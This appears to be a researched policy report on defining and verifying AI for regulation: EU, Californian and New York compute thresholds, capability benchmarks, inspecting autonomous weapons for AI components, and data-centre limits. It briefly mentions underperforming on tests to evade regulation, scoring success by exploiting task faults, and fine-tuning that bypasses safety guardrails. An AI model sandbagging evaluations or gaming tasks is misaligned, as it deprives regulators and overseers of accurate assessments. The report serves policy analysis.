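A harness can still affect how the EU classifies the model inside it. The European Commission may designate a model as posing "systemic risk" even if its training compute is below the threshold, and it notes that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model might therefore come under the stricter rules once people commonly use it to operate computers instead of only to answer questions, even if its weights haven't changed.

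Adding a safeguard generally doesn't take a model out of the category. The European Commission reasons that safety measures can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that the model still presents that risk. Under New START, by contrast, the United States could stop counting a bomber after removing some switches and connectors. The European approach suits software better because a filter is usually separate from the weights, so someone can steal the weights without the filter.

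Courts have also had to separate models from systems. Sun and colleagues recount that in September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that routinely produced sexually explicit text. The developers argued that this ability came with the language model they had bought from another company. The court looked at what they had built around the model, including changes to the system prompt and the settings of its safety constraints. The offence depended on the model's ability, but the app produced such text so regularly because of the developers' own components.

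The American settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, restricted only one component of its system, the database of faceprints. Clearview had to stop giving most private customers access to the database but could keep selling the recognition algorithm. A buyer with its own photographs could presumably build another database, so the settlement protected the people in Clearview's files without removing the ability to recognise faces.

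California's law distinguishes a model from a system less clearly than the EU's does. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from input how to generate outputs, which is close to the EU's definition of a system. Read alone, this definition could cover a model together with its harness. The ambiguity matters less for deciding which models the law covers, because coverage depends on training compute, and a harness adds none.

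### The thresholds in force

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The legal test is therefore capability, and the compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then offer evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The stricter duties for systemic-risk models apply until the Commission accepts that evidence.

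| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates that the provider must document the model and follow copyright rules |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption that the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original training compute | Indicates that the company making the change becomes a provider |
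| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer must publish a report on each new model, with further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same as California |

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model. For each piece of training text, or token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens,

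training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10²⁵. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but a large training run may use only 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the European threshold in 29 days. A developer would need 100,000 chips to reach the American threshold in the same time.

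The European Commission lets providers choose between two methods of estimating training compute. A regulator who doubts the result can compare the two, but both use information that the provider holds, such as the number of tokens or the hours of chip use. The Commission has had stronger powers to obtain this information since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In California, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

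Developers often keep training a model after its release and sell the result under a new name. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as the same model. This is a counting rule, like the one START used for the warheads on a missile. The Commission adopted it for legal certainty, because it could not find a good boundary between minor and major changes. But the last version may be far more capable than the first. An outsider may also need unpublished training details to know whether a newly named release counts as a new model.

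The one-third rule applies when another company modifies a model. A company that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP meets the indicator for becoming a provider only if it uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP for further training. Fine-tuning 200 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of that threshold. Yet Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning can bypass a model's safety guardrails. The underlying European test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could in principle act on a much smaller modification. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

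The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distillation, a way around the compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability for much less computation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computation, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version follows California's definition of covered models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. That definition counts later fine-tuning of an existing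 model but has no separate provision for distillation.

Under European rules, the provider of a distilled model must count the computation used to generate any training data that is not public, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a new model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those, adds 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a quarter of the European threshold, even if training the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP.

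### How better training lowers the compute needed

Better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training procedures keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months.

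If the halving time is H months, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/H)

after t months. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
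| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |

On any of these estimates, a capability that a developer could only just reach under California's threshold would take well below that amount of training compute a year later. Within about a year and a half to four years, it would also take less than the European threshold.

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than their results suggest. The formula also leaves out methods that can improve a finished model a good deal with little further training, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers. The AI Act's drafters allowed for some of these problems, describing training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in a recital available on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

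Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, at least if it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. But the debate in Europe has mostly been about raising it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever those models improve. When the European Commission explained its choice of 10²⁵, it said that only a handful of companies developed models above that threshold. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

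France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold by itself, and the Act names "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to do so. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

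A higher threshold would fit the Act's wording, since a model that only equals the best of 2023 is no longer among the most advanced. But it would do less to address the worry that such a model could help someone carry out an attack. If compute needs halve every eight months, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP did in 2023. Raising the threshold tenfold would thus exempt models considerably more capable than those it covered when the drafters chose it. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether society has become better at defending itself since then, which a compute figure cannot measure.

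### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

California's law also uses capability thresholds, but requires developers to set them. Under the text in AGORA, a company with a covered model and more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must comply with the framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify which test results would place a model above a threshold.

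OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In its 2025 edition, a model could reach the Critical level for cyber attacks if, with the help of tools, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Because this definition includes tools, the threshold applies to a model together with a harness, which is a system in the terms that Sun and colleagues propose.

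In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began a limited release two days later. Most users received a version that refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks, while a few testers could use the full capabilities. OpenAI thus classified Astra by its abilities without these restrictions, as the European rules on safety measures also require.

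The August statement set a lower standard of proof than would be needed to find that Astra could carry out such attacks. This is sensible for a safety policy. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform a task once, but repeated failures may only mean that they have not found the right method. A law that used the same standard would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer and would also cover some models that can't do what the law describes.

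Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both findings can be true, because a model could greatly speed up experts' work on a known weapon without helping them invent a new one. But it takes judgment to decide how much help is "significant" and how different a weapon must be to count as novel, so an inspector might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same test results. By contrast, two people who multiply the same chip specifications will get the same total processing performance.

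Another difficulty is that no separate part of these models produces the ability the thresholds describe. Anthropic has presented Mythos as a general-purpose model that is particularly good at coding. Mondaq attributes the model's skill in cyber security to those broader abilities, since software that can understand and modify complex programs can also find their flaws. A regulator therefore can't look for a cyber attack component the way an inspector looks for a gas generator, and has to rely on tests.

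### One model with several scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model as it works. The Foundation published both results on the same day, so the gap does not reflect months of progress.

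If a law covered every model that scored above 80 per cent, Astra would be covered with one harness and exempt with the other, so the law would need to specify the harness as well as the score. The comparison does not show that OpenAI's harness could produce a high score with a weaker model, because that would require testing other models with the same features. The 62.7 per cent is still a valid measure of how Astra compares with its competitors under equal conditions, while the 99.9 per cent is closer to what a well-equipped user can get from it. A regulator worried about misuse would care more about the second figure. A high score on puzzles is only indirect evidence that a model can do anything dangerous.

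METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon. Its testers give a model tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours, and fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, using three different rules for scoring its attempts. A scoring rule may need to specify, for example, whether a model succeeds if it reaches the right result by exploiting a fault in the task.

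The largest value is about 24 times the smallest. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. A 24-fold difference is about 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule made as much difference as a year and a half of progress at that rate.

Part of the explanation is that the curve becomes very sensitive when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available. In a simple version of the curve, the probability p of completing a task of length t satisfies

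p / (1 − p) = h / t,

where h is the time horizon. Imagine that the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and that there are 20 of them. If the model completes 8, then p is 0.4 and h is 16 × 0.4/0.6, or about 11 hours. If it completes 16, h is 64 hours, and if it completes 19, h is 304 hours. (These are invented numbers, and METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths.) Reclassifying just three attempts would raise the horizon from 64 to 304 hours, although nobody had given the model a task longer than 16.

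METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it did not consider the June figures robust. Two of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol are well above that limit, so they don't show that the model can do a task that would take a person seven or eight working weeks. Despite their spread, the three values still give some information about the model's ability. A legal threshold of eight hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under all three rules, while a threshold of 40 hours would cover it under only two. The choice of rule therefore affects whether models near the threshold are covered, and the developers of those models have the most reason to argue over scoring.

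### The case for measuring capability anyway

Capability rules need careful drafting because capability measurements are unstable, but that doesn't make training compute a better measure of what concerns legislators. They worry that a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. If one model can do this after 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training and another cannot after 5 × 10²⁵, the European presumption initially misclassifies both, and only a capability assessment can correct the errors. The Commission can designate the first model, and the second model's provider can contest its classification.

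A rule can also specify the conditions of a test. The American chip rule of 2022 did this by rating each chip at its highest achievable performance. A rule for AI models could use the highest score that independent testers obtain with any harness available to them, and specify how to score an attempt that exploits a faulty task. Two laboratories might then agree more often on whether a model crosses the threshold.

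A model can cross a capability threshold after it has been tested, even if nobody alters its weights. Suppose a regulator finds in March that a model with downloadable weights scores 70 per cent, below a threshold of 80 per cent, and in September someone publishes a better harness that raises the score to 90. The model now meets the definition, and thousands of people may already have copies. A compute threshold does not have this problem, because the number of operations used in a completed training run does not change. Testers also need to know that a model is performing as well as it can, since a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to submit one that performs poorly in tests.

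The two tests also become available at different times. The European Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before a large run begins, when they can still prepare security and arrange outside testing. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and by then its weights can be stolen. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which developers to watch early, while capability is more useful for deciding what restrictions a finished model needs. The EU's presumption largely works this way, but it covers models below the compute threshold only if the Commission designates them. As training becomes more efficient, the EU will miss a growing number of capable models each year unless the Commission lowers the threshold or tests more of the models below it.

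## Proposals for inspecting weapons for AI components

A drone that fires only on an operator's order and a drone that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and warhead. No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to look for AI inside such machines, so the methods exist only as proposals. In the most detailed proposal, a 2021 paper on drones and similar machines, Mittelsteadt asks whether a machine contains AI and which of its functions that AI could control. The second question matters more for most of the rules campaigners want, since few people object to AI that only steers a drone around trees.

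### Dividing the weapon into zones

Many experts assumed that an inspector would have to see all of a weapon's software, because any unread part might contain a hidden program that controls the gun. Mittelsteadt thinks governments are unlikely to allow this. The operating system, which coordinates everything else, is usually among the parts that a government guards most closely. Even if a government did allow it, the inspectors would have to work through very long programs, some produced by machine learning and unreadable even to specialists.

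He proposes inspecting much less. A weapon consists of subsystems for functions such as sensing, navigation, communication and firing, each with its own programs, only some of which may use AI. He compares it to an iPhone, which contains both the voice assistant Siri and an unrelated torch app. Apple would sooner let a stranger read the torch app's code than the operating system's. Similarly, a government might let inspectors examine the few subsystems that carry out a regulated function, but not the others.

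A subsystem that inspectors may examine is called a verification zone, and one that stays closed is called a quarantine zone. The owner can keep a subsystem closed to protect its secrets, but inspectors then presume that it contains AI. If a closed subsystem can send orders to the weapon, inspectors treat the weapon as if an AI could fire it.

The owner therefore has to separate the zones. The simplest way is an air gap, with no wire or other link between them. But a weapon usually needs some information from the rest of the machine, such as its position, so Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint for these cases. This is an interface through which every instruction to a verification zone must pass. It checks where each instruction came from and blocks any from unauthorised sources. Inspectors could then concentrate on the one fairly short program that decides which instructions get through.

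A checkpoint can also allow some kinds of instructions from an AI and block others. Mittelsteadt calls this a "centaur checkpoint" and gives the example of a navigation AI that is allowed to send target coordinates to the weapon but not the order to fire. This would satisfy a rule that a human must give the order, but it may not provide the human control that the rule's supporters wanted. If the AI supplies the coordinates and the operator has two seconds to press a button, the AI has largely chosen the target. Inspectors can trace the order to a person, but they can't tell from the code how much thought that person gave it.

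### Tracing the order to fire

Suppose a treaty requires a human to approve every use of force, and an inspector examines an armed drone. Mittelsteadt treats the drone's weapon-release subsystem as a verification zone and its fuel management system as a quarantine zone. The inspector first checks that the release subsystem contains no AI, then lists every source that can send the subsystem instructions. If a source is a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot certify the drone. If it is another verification zone, the inspector examines that zone in the same way, and continues until each path ends at a human.

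In effect, the inspector draws a map with a point for each subsystem and an arrow for each possible instruction, then starts at the weapon and follows the arrows backwards. The drone complies only if this search never reaches a closed subsystem or an AI. One hidden arrow can make the result wrong, so the inspector must know every connection, including those the drone does not use in normal flight. The table applies the method to an imaginary drone.

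| Subsystem | Open to inspectors? | Connection | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's console on the ground | Yes | Sends the order to fire by radio | Passes if no program on the ground can send the order |
| Navigation computer | No | Sends position and height to the release unit | Passes only if a checkpoint rejects orders to fire from this source |
| Video processor | No | Sends pictures to the operator's screen and nowhere else | Passes |
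| Maintenance socket | No | Can load new software into the release unit | Fails |

The first row shows that the ground station, like the drone, has to be a verification zone, because an order that arrives by radio may come from a person or from a program in the ground station. A secret code attached to each order can prove which console it came from, but not that a person pressed the button, because a computer can hold the same code.

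Mittelsteadt suggests that governments agree in advance on standard zones, label components in the same way and write explanations into the code. Engineers who know that foreigners will read a subsystem can keep secret technology out of it. He admits that this would be hard with existing weapons, whose subsystems are often too interconnected to divide. A checkpoint could slow the machine down, and showing code to a rival could help its hackers.

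He expects states to build zones into new weapons over many years, and notes that the United States took decades to meet its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That comparison may be too hopeful for drones, because a manufacturer may redesign a small drone every few months, whereas the chemical stockpile was old and did not change while the United States was destroying it. Zones seem better suited to large, expensive aircraft that stay in service for decades.

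### Checking that the code stays the same

A government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt describes several ways to detect changes. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors who have approved the code in a verification zone can therefore keep its hash without holding any secrets. On their next visit they calculate the hash again, and if it differs, the code has changed.

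An owner could try to write a forbidden program with the same hash as the approved one. Mittelsteadt thinks this might take decades, but it would take far longer with SHA-256, the common hash function he uses as an example. SHA-256 produces a string of 256 bits. Because the owner writes both programs, its easiest approach is to search for a matching pair before the first inspection, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10²¹ attempts per second, roughly the speed of all the computers in the Bitcoin network together, the search would last about 11 billion years. A mathematician might still find a shortcut, as has happened with older hash functions, so a treaty would need a procedure for replacing the function.

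It would be much easier to deceive the equipment that calculates the hash. A hash describes only the file it was calculated from. If the drone's own computer calculates it, the country being inspected could program the computer to hash a stored copy of the approved code while running something else. Inspectors would need to read the memory with their own equipment and be sure that they had found all of it. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. He calls this somewhat invasive, and few armies would want a weapon that regularly transmits a signal.

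Even an honest repair to the approved code changes its hash, and inspectors then have to approve the new version. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an army might update its software to improve performance on the eve of a conflict, and that other governments might take the resulting alert as proof of cheating. They also mention storing the approved code in memory that nobody can rewrite, or building it into a chip's circuits. The owner would then have to replace a physical part to change the function. Cheating would still be possible, but inspectors know how to seal parts and check the seals.

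Mittelsteadt's second method is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people cannot read it but computers can still run it. Inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it with the code they find later. Obfuscation seems worse than hashing in nearly every respect. A foreign government would hold a working program, which it could run to find out what the weapon does or search for weaknesses. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that an attacker could unscramble the best obfuscated code of the time in about a day. Scrambling also hides whether the program contains AI, so inspectors would have to determine that before the owner scrambled the code.

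The last method uses Van Eck radiation, the faint radio waves that electronic circuits give off as they work. A sensor on the drone would record the patterns the approved code produces and report any unfamiliar pattern. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the code, because the recordings are too garbled to reconstruct a complex program from. Mittelsteadt cites laboratory work in which similar equipment detected nearly all the malicious software researchers had inserted.

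Emissions are harder to check on a drone in a war than on a computer in a laboratory. They change as chips age, and power lines and jammers add signals of their own. Mittelsteadt says engineers would have to correct for these effects, and that AI programs which adjust themselves in use may produce changing patterns even when nobody has cheated. A forbidden change might also produce a familiar pattern. For example, the owner of an approved neural network that recognises landmarks for navigation might replace its weights with others that recognise people. If the two networks have the same structure, the chip performs the same operations in the same order. The sensor might detect little difference, whereas a hash that included the weights would change completely.

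He requires the sensor only to signal that inspectors should return, not to prove a violation. This is reasonable if they can return quickly and false alarms are rare. If 1,000 drones carry sensors and each gives one false alarm a year, inspectors will have about three false alarms to investigate each day.

### Looking for AI chips

Governments that refuse to show any code could let inspectors look at the hardware instead. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive, because inspectors learn little about a chip's design by glancing at it but can learn everything about a program by reading its code. They would check that the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to AI elsewhere. He calls the method blunt and suggests using it first, to decide which machines need closer inspection.

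The value of inspecting chips depends on whether AI weapons contain chips that ordinary weapons lack. Mittelsteadt relied on a January 2019 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for a particular kind of task. He concluded that inspectors could soon identify most AI weapons by their chips. Even if the forecast had been right, a government could easily have evaded inspection by using the kinds of chips that made up the other 30 per cent.

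Some recent weapons fit his expectation fairly well. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. It reported that the drone used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and other machines that process camera images. The Jetson gets its AI speed mainly from a graphics processor, so it is not the kind of chip McKinsey had in mind, but an inspector with a list of products could recognise it.

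Cheaper drones are harder to classify by their components because their targeting software may run on ordinary computers. In 2024 Ukrainian developers told Reuters that they hoped to run such software on the Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists, for about $150 per drone. The software would lock on to a shape in the camera image. A Raspberry Pi does most of its computing on an ordinary processor and is used in many civilian products.

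By a rough calculation, such a small computer can be enough. One widely used small network for finding objects in pictures needs about 9 billion operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, it needs 90 billion operations per second, which a good four-core processor can just manage. Nvidia's A100, which the 2022 American export rule barely covered, can run at more than 3,000 times that rate. Following an object that a person has already marked takes less computation than finding one. This supports Mittelsteadt's caveat that a small drone may not need an AI chip.

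Chipmakers have also started to put AI circuits into ordinary chips. For example, NXP sells the i.MX 8M Plus for cameras and industrial machines, and the chip contains both four general-purpose processor cores and a neural-network unit. An inspector who finds one in a drone knows that the drone could run AI quickly, but not whether it does. The manufacturer may have bought the chip for its price or its video functions and left the neural-network unit unused.

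Specialised AI circuits did become common, as the forecast implied, but this made them less useful as a sign of AI. A ban on every chip with such a circuit would cover many harmless machines, and limiting the ban to separate AI chips would miss much of what inspectors are looking for. Mittelsteadt's second caveat, that inspectors must be able to recognise an AI chip, has become harder to satisfy. It would remain hard even if inspectors could image the inside of a chip, because an image of the AI circuit doesn't show whether any software uses it.

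### Guidance kits for existing drones

Manufacturers also sell AI guidance as a separate kit, containing a small computer, that makes a manually flown drone partly autonomous. In July 2025 the drone company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 of these kits to Ukraine under a US Defense Department contract reportedly worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The pilot marks a target in the camera picture, reportedly from as far as a kilometre away, and the drone then follows it without further help, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack.

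A kit of this kind suits a component-based definition in some respects. It has a name and a manufacturer, it plugs into the drone, and an inspector can see whether it is there. Removing it also removes the function that the rule is about. But the owner can reinstall it far more cheaply than the US Air Force could restore a converted B-52H, and probably without a workshop.

Suppose an army removes the kits from 10,000 drones and keeps them in a warehouse. With 20 technicians on shift around the clock, each fitting four kits an hour, it could refit them all in 125 hours, or just over five days. Monthly inspections would probably not catch this work before it was finished. The army could also fit the kits at the front, a few drones at a time, where inspectors are unlikely to go.

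Inspectors might do better to count AI kits than to examine drones. They could watch factories, record serial numbers, and require owners to destroy surplus kits instead of storing them. This works best when few companies make the kits, and badly when a soldier can assemble a substitute from a hobby computer, a camera and free software.

A treaty could instead adopt a counting rule, as START did for warheads, and treat every drone that can accept a kit as if it had one. Many small drones have flight controllers that take instructions from an additional computer through a standard socket, which civilian users need for surveying and photography, and the rule would cover most of these drones. A government that accepts this would in effect be limiting small drones in general, and would not need to inspect them for AI components.

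### Limiting features that anyone can see

Lamberth and Scharre propose limits on features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as a drone's size, weight, endurance and payload, even when the real worry is the AI. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones instead of trying to permit only the "dumb" ones. Their precedents include the INF Treaty, which covered missiles regardless of their warheads.

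A ban on small armed drones doesn't require inspectors to trace instructions or recognise chips, and a software update can't make a drone smaller. A drone's weight is hard to change, but a soldier can hang a grenade under a camera drone in minutes. The weapon is therefore a removable component too, and an inspector who visits before it is attached sees only a camera drone.

The larger obstacle is that armies want these weapons. Lamberth and Scharre found that past attempts at arms control succeeded mostly with weapons of little military value. By that standard, a ban on armed small drones has poor prospects, since both sides in the war in Ukraine depend on them. Armies would lose less from a ban that covered only autonomous drones, but it would be much harder to verify. Lamberth and Scharre's proposal makes more sense for weapons that no army relies on yet, which they say are sometimes easier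 to ban.

Their history also includes a warning about rules that name a part. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when an army released it from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany instead opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas, which the wording technically allowed. The protocol on blinding lasers avoided this problem by banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, without setting a limit on their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. However, the protocol defines the lasers by their purpose, and few armies seem to have had much use for them anyway.

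States could also regulate behaviour, for instance how close an autonomous warship may come to other ships and how it must signal before using force. Other crews could check compliance by watching the ship, without reading its code. But a software update can change how the ship behaves in a war, and outsiders can't observe what an AI does in a nuclear command centre.

States could also control computing hardware. Lamberth and Scharre favour controlling the hardware used to train models, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks, while running a finished model takes far less computing power. This may help with large general-purpose models, but it would do little about a network small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, which a developer can train on a few ordinary graphics cards.

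### How the UN talks define an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has been drafting possible rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components" that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by ..." in those tasks.

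The draft's definition is capability-based, since it mentions components but does not name any. It also does not mention AI, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that not all autonomous weapons use it. A gun that fires at anything warm and moving within a fixed area could meet the definition with a heat sensor and a few lines of ordinary code, while a remotely controlled drone that uses AI to hold its position in the wind would not.

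A search for AI chips could therefore wrongly clear the gun and wrongly flag the drone. Mittelsteadt's method of tracing the order to fire fits the UN definition better, as long as inspectors look for any path that bypasses the operator, not only paths that begin in an AI. They would also have to trace how the target is selected, because the definition covers selection as well as attack.

The guidance kits are a borderline case. If the pilot picks out a particular vehicle and the drone only follows it, the drone probably falls outside the definition, because a human has identified and selected the target. New software that picks out vehicles by itself could bring the same drone within the definition without any change to the hardware. That drone would still count if the pilot set the criteria in advance, since the draft covers systems whose operator sets the parameters of the target. Because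 the definition uses the word "integrated", a drone stored in one building and its kit in another may not be a weapon system of this kind until someone connects them.

Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". Critics said that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair kept the word but added that a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. This helps verification a little, because an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a drone is meant for people or for tanks.

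In a working paper for the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The same camera and computer can recognise a person or a truck, so to verify such a ban, inspectors would have to examine the training data and the weights, or test the weapon on both kinds of target.

The draft of December 2025 would have each state carry out its own legal reviews, including reviews of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and share its practices voluntarily. It gives no state the right to inspect another's weapons. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during an attack. Code hashes could help to check this, but each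 state would choose its own methods.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to UN transcripts. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 states the next day, before the text was public. Türkiye, however, told a UN meeting that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and that references to human control did not require constant direct control over a weapon.

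The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single objection would have blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

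## Proposals for verifying limits on AI data centres

A soldier can run targeting software on a hobby computer, but training a leading general-purpose AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings supplied with as much electricity as a town. Most drafts of an international agreement on advanced AI therefore start from the chips, which inspectors can find and count. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions can have the same racks, cables and cooling equipment as one used to train a forbidden model.

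Verifying an agreement on data centres requires evidence of how the owner uses the hardware, as well as where it is. With some weapons, finding the item is enough to show a violation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyber weapons.

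### How a group of chips becomes a controlled item

One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the articles of a treaty led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI because it expects such a system to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign such a treaty today. The draft specifies which computers an agreement would cover, which makes it useful even to readers who doubt its premise.

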